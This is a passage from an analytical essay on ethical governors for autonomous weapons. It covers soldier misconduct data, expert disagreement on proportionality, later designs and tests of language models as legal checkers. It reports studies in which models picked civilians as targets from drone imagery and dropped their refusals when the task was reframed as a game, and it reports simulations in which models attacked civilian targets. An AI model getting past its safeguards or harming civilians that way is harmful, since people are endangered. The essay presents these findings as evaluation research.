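This evidence better supports another of Arkin's proposals, that robots working alongside soldiers could record and report violations. If about half the troops won't promise to report a comrade for killing an innocent person, a robot with no loyalty to the unit would be a useful witness, and it wouldn't need a weapon.

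### Better than which soldiers?

Arkin wants robots that "outperform human soldiers in their ethical capacity under comparable circumstances". This comparative standard is reasonable if the aim is to reduce civilian deaths, and it avoids comparing robots with the idealised human that Heller complains about. But it depends on knowing how soldiers perform and why they fail.

Arkin blames much of the failure on emotion. MHAT IV found that angry troops were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants, and that losing a member of one's team was linked to more violations. In a study of one brigade in Iraq, Warner and colleagues found that combat intensity was the strongest predictor of misconduct, and that post-traumatic stress disorder no longer predicted it once they controlled for combat. This evidence partly supports Arkin, since a robot would not seek revenge for a lost teammate.

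But Arkin's own list of explanations for war crimes also includes unclear orders, the lack of a clearly defined enemy, and pressure from above to produce a high body count. Replacing soldiers with robots doesn't remove these problems. Someone still has to turn an unclear order into a constraint on the robot, and a commander who wants a higher body count can raise the robot's limit on civilian harm.

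Arkin also cites the US Army historian S.L.A. Marshall, who claimed that only 15% of 400 men interviewed in the Second World War had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had the chance. Historians have since questioned the figure, but if it is roughly right, reluctance to kill must have spared many people, probably including some whom the law protected. A fair comparison of soldiers and robots would count those lives in the soldiers' favour, because a robot withholds fire only when its software makes it.

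### Breaking a rule and misunderstanding it

A critic can accept the whole survey and still deny that it supports the case for the governor. Arkin himself quotes the ethicist Martin Cook, who wrote that "we know the standard" of just conduct in war and regularly fall short of it. A soldier who kicks a prisoner usually knows that he shouldn't. The accuracy objection is about a different failure, in which a machine can't tell what the rule requires, so evidence that people often ignore their judgment doesn't show that a machine can judge.

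The distinction matters for predicting results, even though it makes no difference to the prisoner and Arkin's standard is based on results. Removing anger and revenge prevents only the violations they cause, and a robot may add mistakes that no angry soldier would make, such as shelling a tank displayed as a war memorial. To know which army was safer for civilians, we would need the rates of both those violations and those mistakes, and the survey provides neither.

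Some of the troops' problems were problems of judgment. Over a quarter had faced situations in which they didn't know what to do, despite their training. The Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), a report to Congress, blamed part of the difficulty on fighters mixing with civilians, and conceded that no training could cover every scenario or completely prevent violations.

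Training did seem to help, though. In the winter of 2007–08, an American division in Iraq had its officers and sergeants lead 60- to 90-minute discussions of film clips, including a scene from *Platoon* in which soldiers attack villagers. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers from one brigade who answered the survey before the training with 421 from the same brigade who answered it about three months afterwards.

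| Answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Faced situations in which they didn't know how to respond | 30.0% | 11.2% |
| Damaged property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 41.6% | 64.4% |
| Would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% |

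The falls in hitting and kicking and in ignoring the rules of engagement are both small enough to be due to chance. There was no untrained group for comparison, and soldiers whose commanders had just lectured them on ethics may have learned which answers to give. Still, the second group had seen somewhat more combat, which would normally lead to more misconduct, so the training probably did some good.

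This makes Arkin's standard harder to meet. A robot that did unnecessary damage at a rate equivalent to 8% of soldiers would do less of it than the brigade did before its training, but more than the brigade did afterwards. An army deciding whether to buy the robot should compare it with the soldiers it could have if it spent the same money on them instead.

### An experiment on proportionality

The survey gives little evidence about whether people apply the law well when they try to. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable protection*, tested this for the rule against excessive civilian harm. They gave two wartime scenarios to 289 academic experts on the law or ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 American citizens, and asked how much civilian harm would be legitimate in each.

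Nobody could mark the answers right or wrong, because the law doesn't specify a number. The researchers therefore looked for three qualities that any reliable judgment should have:

- **Agreement:** experts who consider the same case should give similar answers.
- **Sensitivity:** answers should change when a relevant fact changes, such as the value of the target.
- **Resistance to bias:** answers should not change because of something irrelevant, such as the wording of the question.

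Unlike the ordinary citizens, the academics and officers did well on sensitivity, and they understood the principle in the abstract. But the members of each expert group didn't agree with one another enough for the researchers to call their agreement reasonable. Statman and colleagues conclude that the rule may not reliably protect civilians even when an army is trying to follow it.

These results fit together more easily than they might seem to. Imagine three officers who all think a command post is worth four times as much as a tank. The first would accept 1 civilian death for the tank and 4 for the command post, the second 5 and 20, and the third 25 and 100. They all respond to the value of the target in the same way, but if a strike on the command post would probably kill 15 people, one of them forbids it and the others allow it. If N is the number of deaths an officer will accept and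 V is the military value of the target, then

N = k × V

and they disagree only about k. Sulitzeanu-Kenan describes the problem in much the same way in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*. The researchers had hoped that experts would help them find this coefficient, he explains, "but they couldn't".

Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian casualties than American officers did, and American academics also differed from non-American academics. We can't infer from this how each army will fight, since the Israeli military reportedly adopted a limit of 20 civilians per strike in 2023. Israeli civilians also don't seem to share the officers' caution. Survey experiments by Sagan, Valentino and a co-author found Israelis more likely than Americans or Britons to put protecting their own soldiers ahead of protecting foreign civilians, although the officers faced a different trade-off.

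Political opinion also affects these judgments. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016) describes an experiment in which 331 lawyers and legal academics judged the targeted killing of suspected terrorists. Their answers varied with the relevant facts, but also with their ideological preferences. They seem to have understood the case correctly but weighed it differently, as there was no sign that they distorted the facts to suit their preferences. Asking them to work through a longer legal test, including whether a less harmful method was available, did not remove the effect. PsyPost describes more recent research in which people on the left and right differed over accepting civilian casualties, even in a study run during the first months of the war between Israel and Hamas.

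Two scenarios on paper are a limited test. A real commander may have lawyers, analysts and a superior to consult, and his country's rules of engagement may narrow the choice, so officers in one headquarters probably agree more than officers answering alone. But the experiment also left out fear, fatigue and time pressure. Quist's *The Problem with Proportionality in War* quotes the psychologist Paul Slovic and the legal scholar Amichai Cohen, who warn that gut instinct and emotion can cut such deliberations short.

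### Whether there is a right answer to get wrong

The accuracy objection depends on human judgment finding answers that a rule-based machine would miss. Wide disagreement makes that harder to believe. The three officers' limits for the command post were 4, 20 and 100. If there is a correct limit, and we count any answer within a factor of two of it as right, at most one officer is right. A critic who says that a governor set at 20 would get the case wrong therefore has to explain how he knows that the correct limit isn't close to 20.

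He could reply that the law was never meant to give a single number. The legal scholar Ziv Bohrer argues that the law is deliberately a flexible standard rather than a fixed rule, and that reasonable commanders will often weigh the same facts differently. On this view, 4 and 20 might both be lawful, and a commander breaks the law only if he goes beyond what any reasonable commander would accept. This describes the law well, but Bohrer adds that such a standard requires trust in the people who apply it. If the reasonable range runs from 4 to 100, the standard gives the people near the command post very little protection.

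Experts can disagree about intermediate cases and still agree about extreme ones, so their disagreement does not excuse every error. Almost nobody would accept two civilian deaths to destroy a tank whose crew has surrendered, and a governor that allowed the strike would be wrong by almost any expert's standard. The accuracy objection is therefore strongest when a machine misses a fact that settles the matter, and weakest when everyone knows the facts and still disagrees.

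The same evidence gives some support to the authority objection. If there were a correct limit, it might not matter much who found it. But where the law allows a limit of either 4 or 20, somebody has to choose and answer for that choice to the people it affects. A commander could make the choice when he sets the governor's limit, so this doesn't show that it must be made just before each shot.

### What a programmer could encode

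Experts agree that a more valuable target justifies more harm, and a programmer can encode that easily. Arkin's table already does so, since its limits never become stricter as the target becomes more important. But the programmer also needs the size of each limit, and the experiment found no agreed figure. If the experts don't share a figure, a better interface or a longer interview won't produce one.

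An army could use the median answer from a panel, which for the three officers is 20, but the result would depend on who sat on the panel. Israeli officers would probably produce a stricter governor than American officers, and no treaty makes the median opinion of experts binding. A larger panel would cancel out individual quirks but not a bias that most members shared.

Training a model on experts' decisions wouldn't avoid the choice either. If the experts label the same strike differently, the model will learn some mixture of their views or the view of whoever labelled the most cases. Its score would also depend on whose answers the testers used, since a model that copied the first officer perfectly would look far too cautious to the third.

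A more promising approach for a machine that can only veto shots is to allow a strike only if nearly all the experts on a panel would allow it. The army then wouldn't need to know which expert was right. With the three officers, the limit for a command post would be 4 civilian deaths, and the governor would comply with the law as long as the strictest officer did. But the army would give up every strike that the other officers considered lawful and the strictest did not. If one expert in ten would accept no civilian deaths and the army wanted 95% of the panel to approve, the limit would be zero, and the army would use the robot only where it expected to kill no civilians.

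A governor would also make decisions more uniform, which could be good or bad. Suppose half an army's commanders accept up to 2 civilian deaths for a certain type of target and half accept up to 20, and over a year they consider 100 strikes that would each kill 10 civilians. If the cases reach them at random, they will approve about 50, and about 500 civilians will die. A governor set by one of the cautious commanders would approve none, while one set by any of the others would approve all 100, and 1,000 civilians would die. Civilians' safety would no longer depend on which officer was on duty, but it would depend heavily on one decision that few of them could ever see. However, a bad limit in a governor is easier to correct than the habits of many commanders.

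### Judging the commander or the procedure

Three of the researchers, Steven de Wijze, Daniel Statman and Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, returned to their results in *In Bello Proportionality* (2022). They argue that disagreement this wide casts serious doubt on whether experts can give soldiers practical guidance, and they suggest approaching the rule through virtue ethics. Philosophers in this tradition, including McDowell, judge actions by the character they express rather than by a formula or by results alone. In assessing an air strike, they would ask whether the commander decided as someone who took civilian lives seriously would have.

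That would explain how two commanders could reach different numbers without either doing wrong. It gives a programmer very little to use, because the governor has no character to assess, although one could still ask how conscientiously people set its limits. It also makes civilians' safety depend on soldiers' attitudes, and fewer than half the troops in MHAT IV agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect. Senior officers who approve air strikes may well do better. But two conscientious commanders could still choose 4 and 20, and that difference matters more to people living near the target than the commanders' motives do.

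Since nobody agrees on the number, Cohen, who directs a national security programme at the Israel Democracy Institute, would instead judge what the army did before deciding to attack and how it investigated the harm afterwards. Cohen and Zlotogorski develop this approach in *Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, emphasising precautions. An investigator can establish whether a commander had recent information about who was in the building, whether he considered a smaller weapon, and whether he warned the residents.

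Much of this suits a governor better than the original rule does. Software can block a weapon's release until someone has confirmed each step, and keep a record for the investigation. Some questions still need judgment. For example, Cohen and Zlotogorski note that lawyers dispute whether an army must use accurate but expensive weapons. Schwarz and Renic's example of approving a target every 45 seconds also suggests that a checklist can become a formality.

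A careful procedure cannot entirely replace the number, either, because the proportionality rule still applies however well the staff prepared the attack. If a commander checked the intelligence, chose the smallest suitable bomb, warned the residents and then knowingly killed 60 of them to destroy one truck, an investigator would still have to decide whether 60 was too many.

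## Do later designs escape the objection?

Arkin's own governor advanced little beyond the simulated drone. He received little feedback on it from the Defense Department, and no army has publicly said that it fields a weapon with a similar check. Shim and Arkin (2017), in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, adapted the idea for a robot that assists a person with Parkinson's disease and that person's caregiver. The disease weakens control of the facial muscles, so a caregiver can mistake a blank expression for indifference. The robot steps in when, under its rules, it detects that either person is losing dignity. A needless interruption causes an awkward moment, so researchers can discover missing rules with much less risk than on a battlefield.

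Arkin's public position is also more cautious than his critics sometimes suggest. In 2019 he published *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation* with six other researchers, including Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, two prominent supporters of a ban. The paper proposed a temporary moratorium, allowing for exceptions, on autonomous weapons that target people. Arkin has long preferred a moratorium to a ban because he thinks research might show that such weapons would spare civilians.

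### A veto for the obvious cases

The least ambitious of the later designs is minimally-just AI, or MinAI, an Australian proposal by Galliott and Scholz (2018). In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, they ask why a missile with an advanced seeker shouldn't recognise a red cross and abort its strike. Under their proposal, people choose the target in the usual way and send its details to the weapon. On the way to the target, the weapon's software looks for protected symbols, protected sites such as hospitals and schools, and signs of surrender. If it finds one that the targeting staff didn't expect, it calls off the attack and logs the reason.

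Galliott and Scholz contrast this with Arkin's governor, which they call the most advanced prototype of a "maximally-just" machine, one designed to work out everything the law permits or requires. They think such complex reasoning makes fatal errors more likely. They overstate the complexity of Arkin's prototype, which used only simple propositional logic. MinAI is simpler mainly because it does less. It has no obligations to fire, no military necessity levels and no table of acceptable harm.

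The hospital constraint in Arkin's governor had no exception for hospitals used to harm the enemy. MinAI avoids this problem because it intervenes only when the protected object is unexpected. If the staff already know about a clinic and have decided that it has lost its protection, MinAI doesn't block an attack on it. For the same reason, MinAI can prevent an attack that results from an oversight, but it won't stop a commander who knowingly orders an unlawful attack on a hospital.

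Galliott and Scholz report no test and don't estimate how many lives MinAI would save. Some invented numbers show what the answer depends on. Suppose air strikes in a war kill 1,000 civilians, 150 of them at sites that MinAI could in principle recognise. If the staff had overlooked half of those sites, and the weapon recognised 80% of the overlooked ones in time, it would save

150 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 60

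people. That is well worth having, but it leaves 940 dead, most of them in homes, cars and markets. The law protects them too, but nothing marks them out for a seeker. The language models in *WARBENCH* give another rough indication. Attacks on protected sites made up 27% of their legal violations, and disproportionate force made up 38%. Even a perfect MinAI would do nothing about disproportionate force unless a protected sign happened to be in view.

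Galliott and Scholz's design doesn't cover one of their own examples, a guided bomb that hit a railway bridge as a passenger train was crossing. A passenger train has no red cross and isn't a protected location on a map. An engineer could add moving trains to the list, but armies also travel by train, so the weapon would then have to tell a troop train from a commuter train.

Enemies could also paint a red cross on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is a war crime, and that an army could expose false emblems by checking suspicious sites with the Red Cross. They are more concerned that someone could alter a real emblem so that software misses it. In one experiment, researchers marked stop signs so that a classifier classified every one as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. A second team found that a detector, which has to locate the sign in the scene before classifying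 it, identified all of them correctly. Galliott and Scholz want states to share images and code so that engineers can keep testing for such weaknesses in realistic conditions.

The objection that rules can't capture judgment hardly applies to MinAI, because a person still chooses the target and decides how much harm is acceptable. The design needs only a short list of signs that nearly always mean "don't fire", but it also needs a plan for where the missile will come down after it aborts.

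### Orders that a machine can check

In *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robots Under Human Supervision* (2018), Brutzman, Blais and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School argue that an ethical robot needs orders as precise as those given to a good human crew, not an artificial morality. An officer writes the mission in a fixed vocabulary and adds limits on what the robot may do, which still apply if it loses contact. Before launch, software uses an ontology, a formal description of what the terms mean and how they relate, to check the orders for logical and legal contradictions. The researchers also want thorough simulation and certification before anyone trusts the robot at a distance.

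Suppose an officer orders a robot boat to disable any vessel that enters a harbour, but never to use force against fishing vessels. If the ontology defines a fishing vessel as a kind of vessel, the software can find the conflict before the mission begins. The same kind of check could have found the conflict over the unmarked van that carried wounded fighters and rifles, but only if somebody had already written both rules.

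The officer must still decide which order gives way. A set of orders can also be consistent but unlawful. An instruction to sink everything that comes within 500 metres contradicts no other order if the officer never mentioned civilians. An ontology could include a general rule against attacking civilians, but the robot would then have to identify which boats were civilian.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a much newer proposal, takes a similar approach. It would turn rules of engagement, targeting directives and the commander's intent into machine-readable clauses for a legal officer to review. A "legal interlock" would then apply the clauses before the system acts. For some kinds of attack, several officers would each have a separately administered interlock, and the system could use force only if every interlock allowed it. This resembles the panel in which the strictest of three officers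 sets the limit on civilian deaths. The proposal illustrates mission plans with a fictional search-and-rescue drone and leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

According to the proposal, this arrangement applies the commander's judgment to each engagement "at the speed of the system". But the interlock applies a record of that judgment, which can go out of date, as a preset limit on civilian deaths can.

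### Who sets the weights

Machine-readable orders don't specify how much civilian harm is too much. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023) address the law of targeting more directly in *Model of a Military Autonomous Device Following International Humanitarian Law*. They set out the legal tests a weapon would have to apply and the variables it would need, and design the structure of a hypothetical system that complies with them. Models of this kind represent competing values, such as military advantage and civilian safety, as explicit quantities.

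This improves on Arkin's table, where officers could agree on a word like "medium" but disagree about how many deaths it covers. Officers who disagreed about a target could see exactly which number they differed on, and a lawyer could challenge it. But a commander or someone else with authority still has to enter that number, and experts don't agree on what it should be.

Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, try to get the weights from data. A commander who simulates a huge number of situations can't judge the ethics of each one, so people use their judgment before and after the simulation, first to design the ethical measures and later to choose among the best options. During the simulation, the software sets each measure's weight according to how much that measure varies.

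In their invented example, the software ranks two scenarios by how favourable each is for using an autonomous weapon. Scenario 1 scores 15 on average for force protection, which stands for military advantage, and 4 for proportionality. Scenario 2 scores 8 and 10. The software multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results, using three ways of setting the weights:

| Basis for the weights | Force protection | Proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
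|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the simulated results | 0.54 | 0.46 | **9.94** | 8.92 |
| Comparison between the two measures | 0.50 | 0.50 | **9.5** | 9.0 |
| Comparison with an expert's expectations | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | **9.86** |

If w is the weight of force protection, the scenarios tie when

15w + 4(1 − w) = 8w + 10(1 − w)

which gives w = 6/13, or about 0.46. The methods that use only data put the weight slightly above that, and the expert's figures push it far below. Akay and colleagues conclude that the result shows why human judgment matters.

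It shows that human input matters, but the formula uses that input oddly. A measure gets more weight the further the simulation's result is from the expert's prediction. For proportionality, the expert predicted that the variance would split 0.1 to 0.9 between the scenarios, and the simulation gave 0.2 to 0.8. An exact prediction would have given proportionality a weight of zero, and Scenario 1 would have won by 15 to 8. The weight therefore reflects how wrong the expert was about the simulation, which has little to do with how much civilians' lives matter.

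Akay and colleagues also reason that if casualties are high in every scenario, they vary little and should count for less. That makes some sense for choosing between plans that would all kill about 50 people, since the deaths don't help to distinguish them. But it is a bad way to decide whether to attack at all, and they suggest that an autonomous weapon could use the method for that decision too, with or without an expert's figures. They also assume that someone has found acceptable measures of the ethical attributes and that the decision maker has approved their scale, though much of the dispute over proportionality is about whether anyone can do that.

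### ASIMOV and the measurement of ethical difficulty

Akay and colleagues work at the University of New South Wales, one of seven organisations with contracts under ASIMOV, a programme of DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for speculative research. The others include Lockheed Martin and RTX, formerly Raytheon. ASIMOV develops tests for autonomous weapons but doesn't build the weapons. It aims to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready a machine is to perform in it. "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible," the programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said when DARPA (2024) announced the awards.

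Asaro, one of the governor's critics, told The New Republic that ethics "isn't quantitative" and that people develop moral character partly by learning from poor decisions. When asked whether he worried that arms manufacturers might set the ethical terms for their own weapons, he replied that they do so anyway. Crootof, who was a visiting scholar at DARPA, gave the magazine a more modest reason for the programme, saying it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics.

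The most informative result by late 2026 comes from *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes Kitware. *REBAR* credits DARPA's funding without naming the programme, but its subject and Kitware's $3.9 million ASIMOV contract mean it is almost certainly connected to ASIMOV. It starts with five principles that Pentagon advisers recommended for military AI in 2019, including that it should be responsible and governable. It breaks these down through two intermediate levels into 135 things that a simulation can record, such as whether a drone detected a particular vehicle.

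The software looks up a difficulty from 0 to 100 for each of these observables in a table. Diller and colleagues give the example of recognising vehicles from the air, where the observables are the time of day, rain, fog and altitude. Light rain might have a difficulty of 20 and slightly thicker fog 30. The framework takes the lowest figure, because passing the test shows only that the drone can handle the easiest condition. Diller and colleagues call the result "ethical difficulty", but in this example it measures how hard it is to see.

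The scores can also mislead. Suppose a drone faces three tests with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80. If it passes them all, it scores 30 with a confidence of 100%. If it fails only the easiest, the framework drops that test, so the score rises to 50 and the confidence falls to 67%. A buyer who compared drones by score alone would choose one that failed the easiest test over one that passed all three.

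Diller and colleagues tried the framework on a simulated quadcopter that searched for targets such as a mobile radar. They ran 215 set-ups that varied the number of civilians, how close they were, how well hidden the target was and the direction of approach. The drone recognised both enemies and bystanders well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets near bystanders, even in easy set-ups, because it didn't take into account the people it had recognised. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should use it where civilians are likely to be.

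That finding is useful and didn't require a theory of proportionality, but somebody had to specify what counted as a failure. Engineers set a pass mark for each observable, and users can change the difficulty tables. DARPA's *ASIMOV* page calls adherence to the commander's intent a key part of the programme, so a commander's wishes also help to define the right answer. Matthias's worry about an army that writes its own governor applies here too, since an army could also write the tests for its own systems.

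Another contractor, CoVar, planned a system called GEARS that would represent scenarios and the commander's intent as knowledge graphs, networks of linked facts that both people and machines can read, according to Copernical. The software would use the graph to rate how ethically challenging a scenario was. As with the Navy's ontology, the rating could reflect only the features of a situation that someone had thought to include.

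### Language models as rule-checkers

A language model could fill some of these gaps, because it can respond to features of a case that no programmer listed. An army could in principle replace Arkin's constraint interpreter with one and ask it whether each proposed attack was lawful. Several recent studies have tested abilities that such a checker would need.

Language models answer most questions about the rules correctly. Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR 2025*, gave about twenty models 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and American military ethics regulations. Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o scored highest, at 95.4%, and Mistral 7B scored lowest, at 81.1%. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, several generations old, scored 89.6%.

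However, the questions mostly test whether a model can recall a rule. One describes an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a "significant" military advantage, and asks for the main constraint on it. The correct answer is that the harm must not be excessive. A model can choose that answer without being able to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive. Johns and colleagues had several people review a subset of the questions, and removed those the reviewers disagreed on. This makes the exam fairer, but it removes the kind of case that critics of the governor rely on.

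*WARBENCH* comes closer to testing judgment, because the models had to draft their own plans for situations based on real wars. It scored whether the plans were lawful and recorded how often a model mentioned the legal constraints that applied. Claude Opus 4.6 identified 90.4%, and the small Llama-3.2-3B identified 25.4%. Models that identified more constraints also broke fewer, which suggests that most violations happened because the model missed a rule that applied. Kant used the word "judgment" for the ability to recognize that a rule applies to a case. The better models evidently have a good deal of it, at least when someone describes the situation in words.

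Language models have less judgment when the description of the situation is poor. When researchers replaced 40% of the tactical information with conflicting reports, Claude Opus 4.6's score for decision quality fell from 0.84 to 0.48. The models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the other instead of becoming more cautious. Arkin's governor would do better if the conflicting reports lowered the certainty of the target's identity, because it would then hold fire.

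Size and speed are also problems. The small models took between 26 and 32 seconds per decision on a powerful laptop. That delay hardly matters for a drone that can watch a house all night, but it is far too long for shooting down a missile. Compressing the models saved about ten seconds but made them much worse. Llama-3.2-3B's legal compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5%. Asking models to reason before answering raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points in the five models that could do so, but this also takes time.

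The most relevant evidence for a governor comes from a smaller experiment in the same study, in which five models judged 27 decisions made by other models. They agreed with human experts 88.9% of the time when they worked through checklists written by military lawyers, compared with 71.1% when they relied on their own legal judgment.

The published error rates also show what would have happened if these verdicts had been vetoes. They imply that 13 of the 27 decisions were lawful and 14 were not:

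| | Lawful decisions wrongly blocked | Unlawful decisions let through |
|---|---|---|
| With the lawyers' checklists | 6% | 16% |
| Without them | 20% | 37% |

These percentages are rough because there were so few cases, and newer models may do better. But the checklists more than halved both kinds of error, so much of the judges' reliability came from the lawyers. For proportionality, the lawyers turned the rule into a list of comparisons based on past cases. Critics call this codification impossible, but it worked fairly well for 27 decisions that the experts themselves could settle.

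Even if a model can state the law and identify where it applies, it may not follow it over a long operation. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, one model ran all six countries in each simulation, and together the countries could take up to 252 actions. Attacks on purely civilian targets made up less than 2% of that maximum even for LLaMA-3.1, the worst of the three models. But at least one such attack occurred in two-thirds of its simulations, compared with about a third for GPT-4o and a sixth for Gemini-2.5. The average number of civilian deaths the study assigned to each attack on a civilian or dual-use target also rose, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A fixed limit in a governor at least wouldn't rise over time like this.

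The same study shows how hard it is to score the disputed cases. The models attacked dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, an average of between 14.8 and 17.4 times per simulation, far more often than civilian ones. The study counted these attacks but had no basis for scoring each one as right or wrong, because that depends on proportionality.

Models also perform poorly when they have to work from images. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a test in which the testers gave models pictures taken by drones and satellites and told them to pick out people and targets. The models mostly did as they were told, and many of the people they picked were civilians. Models that at first refused complied when the testers made the task look like a game. An army can't rely on a model's reluctance as its governor if rewording the request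 removes that reluctance.

Suppose an army fits each of these designs to a drone above the house where an enemy fighter and three children are asleep. MinAI finds no emblem and lets the strike go ahead as ordered. With machine-readable orders, the drone does what an officer wrote before the mission. A model with explicit weights compares the children with the fighter using the weights someone entered. A test like REBAR can show beforehand whether the drone ignores bystanders, once someone has defined how close a bystander must be to count. All these designs leave the judgment to people, but they often move it to officers, lawyers and engineers who work earlier and with more time than a soldier at the scene. A language model could give an answer that nobody had written down, but the army would have to check it against experts' answers, and the experts would probably disagree about the children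 in this house.

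## What human work would keep a governor correct?

People have to keep supplying a governor's judgment for as long as it is in service. A constraint that matches the law today may still match it in thirty years, but a list of hospitals can be wrong within a week. Whether a governor is still correct in its fifth year therefore depends on how well people have maintained it since the first.

### What people supply and how long it lasts

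Armies already do most of this work, though seldom in a form that software could use.

| What people supply | Who does the nearest equivalent now | How an error would come to light | How long it stays good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions that stand for the law | Military lawyers who write manuals, and reviewers who check new weapons | A lawyer compares the logical form with the treaty | Decades |
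| Certainty thresholds | Commanders who set the standard for identifying a target | Someone finds out who the people fired on really were | Until the place, the enemy's habits or the sensor changes |
| Military necessity levels and limits on harm | Commanders and their targeting staff | An officer reads the log and disagrees with a decision | Days, sometimes hours |
| Maps of protected sites | Intelligence analysts | Fresh imagery, a call from the hospital, or deaths | Years in peacetime, days in a war |
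| Mission rules | Commanders, with advice from lawyers | Someone compares the loaded rules with the current order | Until the next order |
| Overrides | Commanders who approve exceptions | A lawyer reads the record afterwards | One shot |
| Review of shots fired and shots held back | Damage assessors and civilian-harm investigators | Relatives, journalists or aid groups contradict the findings | It has to keep pace with the fighting |

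Only the legal conditions could stay in memory unchanged for decades. The wording of the treaty protection for people who surrender has not changed since 1977. Someone still has to check the stored version, because the prototype's hospital constraint left out an exception that has been in the Geneva Conventions since 1949.

A legal review before fielding would not be enough to keep a governor correct, because what the governor permits depends on files, such as its list of hospitals, that other people replace every few days. Article 36 of *Additional Protocol I* requires a state that adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use, and the United States reviews its weapons too, although it never ratified the treaty. But reviewers normally finish before the army fields the weapon, so their approval of the software does not cover later versions of those files.

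Maps go stale faster than one might expect. Suppose 5% of the sites on a map change their use every year and nobody updates it. After seven years, the share of wrong entries is

1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 30%

In a city under bombardment, clinics move into basements and schools become shelters, so 5% of the sites on a governor's map might change every week. Without updates, about a third of the map would be wrong after seven weeks.

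Armies would be most tempted to skip reviewing the shots that the governor blocked, because nobody got hurt. Suppose the governor blocks 900 proposed shots and allows 100, and investigators find that 5 of the 100 were unlawful. They still don't know how many of the 900 were lawful. If they also examined 90 of the blocked shots, chosen at random, and found that 9 were lawful, they could estimate that the governor had blocked about 90 lawful shots. Without that estimate, a commander whose troops complain that the robot never fires can only guess how far to loosen its rules. He also can't tell whether enemies have learned to avoid fire by parking beside monuments.

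### What Arkin's design asks of people

Arkin's team acknowledged much of this dependence. Arkin and colleagues assign responsibility to the people who write the rules of engagement, to those who translate them for the machine, and to the operator who sends it out. They want developers to answer for every constraint they add. Their responsibility advisor, which they had partly built by 2009, is software that an operator must get through before a mission:

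1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of the latest training, and a server checks them.
2. The operator picks a mission from a list that a commander has already approved.
3. The software shows each obligation to fire in plain words, with news stories that illustrate the ethical issues, and the operator accepts them one by one.
4. The software shows any prohibition that has changed since the operator's training, and the operator accepts those too.
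5. The operator types his or her name to take responsibility for the mission.

The fourth step shows that the team expected even the stored law to change. Two people must approve any change, and operators must acknowledge in writing that they understand the consequences. But none of the five steps requires anyone to confirm that the map of protected sites is current, and the plain descriptions the operator reads have no effect on the weapon.

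In the team's small test of the advisor, an experimenter played a naive user and checked that the software displayed the right obligations and prohibitions for two missions, one of them the cemetery funeral. The team left for later experiments the question of whether reading them would make operators comply better with the law. By the fortieth mission, operators may be accepting them unread, as people often do with a website's terms.

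The design also lets people overrule the governor. A single operator can stop a shot immediately. To fire when the governor has refused, two authorised people must each send a separate message, after checking off one by one the prohibitions they would be breaking. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues took the idea from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who thought a statesman might break the laws of war only when faced with an imminent catastrophe. They were uneasy about it, and suggested that it might be wiser to leave out the override that permits firing, so that the system could "only err on the side of not firing".

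They expressed both kinds of override in one formula. Let G be true if the governor permits the shot and O be true if the operator overrides it. The robot may fire if

G ⊕ O

where ⊕, "exclusive or", means that exactly one of the two is true. This makes a single signal do two opposite jobs. Suppose the governor permits a shot at a truck, and the operator overrides it because she has seen a child climb in. Both G and O are true, so the robot can't fire. The truck then pulls up beside a hospital, and the governor withdraws its own permission. If the operator's override is still on, exactly one of the two is now true, and the robot may fire. The two-person check ought to catch this, but separate signals would be safer. With K for the two-person permission and S for a stop, the rule would be

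(G ∨ K) ∧ ¬S

and a stop would always mean stop.

Overrides also help people maintain the governor, because each one records a case where an operator rejected its decision. If operators have overruled the same landmark rule ten times in a month, a lawyer reading the reports knows that something is wrong with either the rule or the operators. This method misses errors that the operator and the governor share. An operator who believes that a school is a barracks won't overrule a governor whose map shows a barracks.

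### The convoy in a changed town

The convoy test shows how this happens. In the original scenario, the governor let the drone bomb an enemy convoy from a position that spared a hospital to the west and an apartment building to the north, at some risk to people in a taxi. The town could change while every line of the governor's code stayed the same.

Suppose first that the hospital's staff have fled shelling and now work in an unmarked warehouse. The old building is 400 feet west of the convoy and the warehouse is 550 feet east of it. The GBU-12 bomb damages buildings within 500 feet, so it must land at least 100 feet east of the convoy to spare the old hospital. There it is 450 feet from the warehouse and damages it. A bomb aimed straight at the convoy would have landed 550 feet from the warehouse and left it undamaged. The outdated entry therefore endangers the patients by shifting the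 bomb towards them to save an empty building.

Next, fighters begin to travel in taxis. The mission orders require attacks on enemy convoys, but the perception software learned what a convoy is from pictures of trucks. Three taxis full of fighters don't match, so the robot leaves them alone. This is the safer kind of error, but fixing it can create a more dangerous one. If engineers retrain the software to count several taxis driving together as a convoy, it can label a wedding party an "enemy convoy" with high certainty, and the governor will then apply the obligation to attack.

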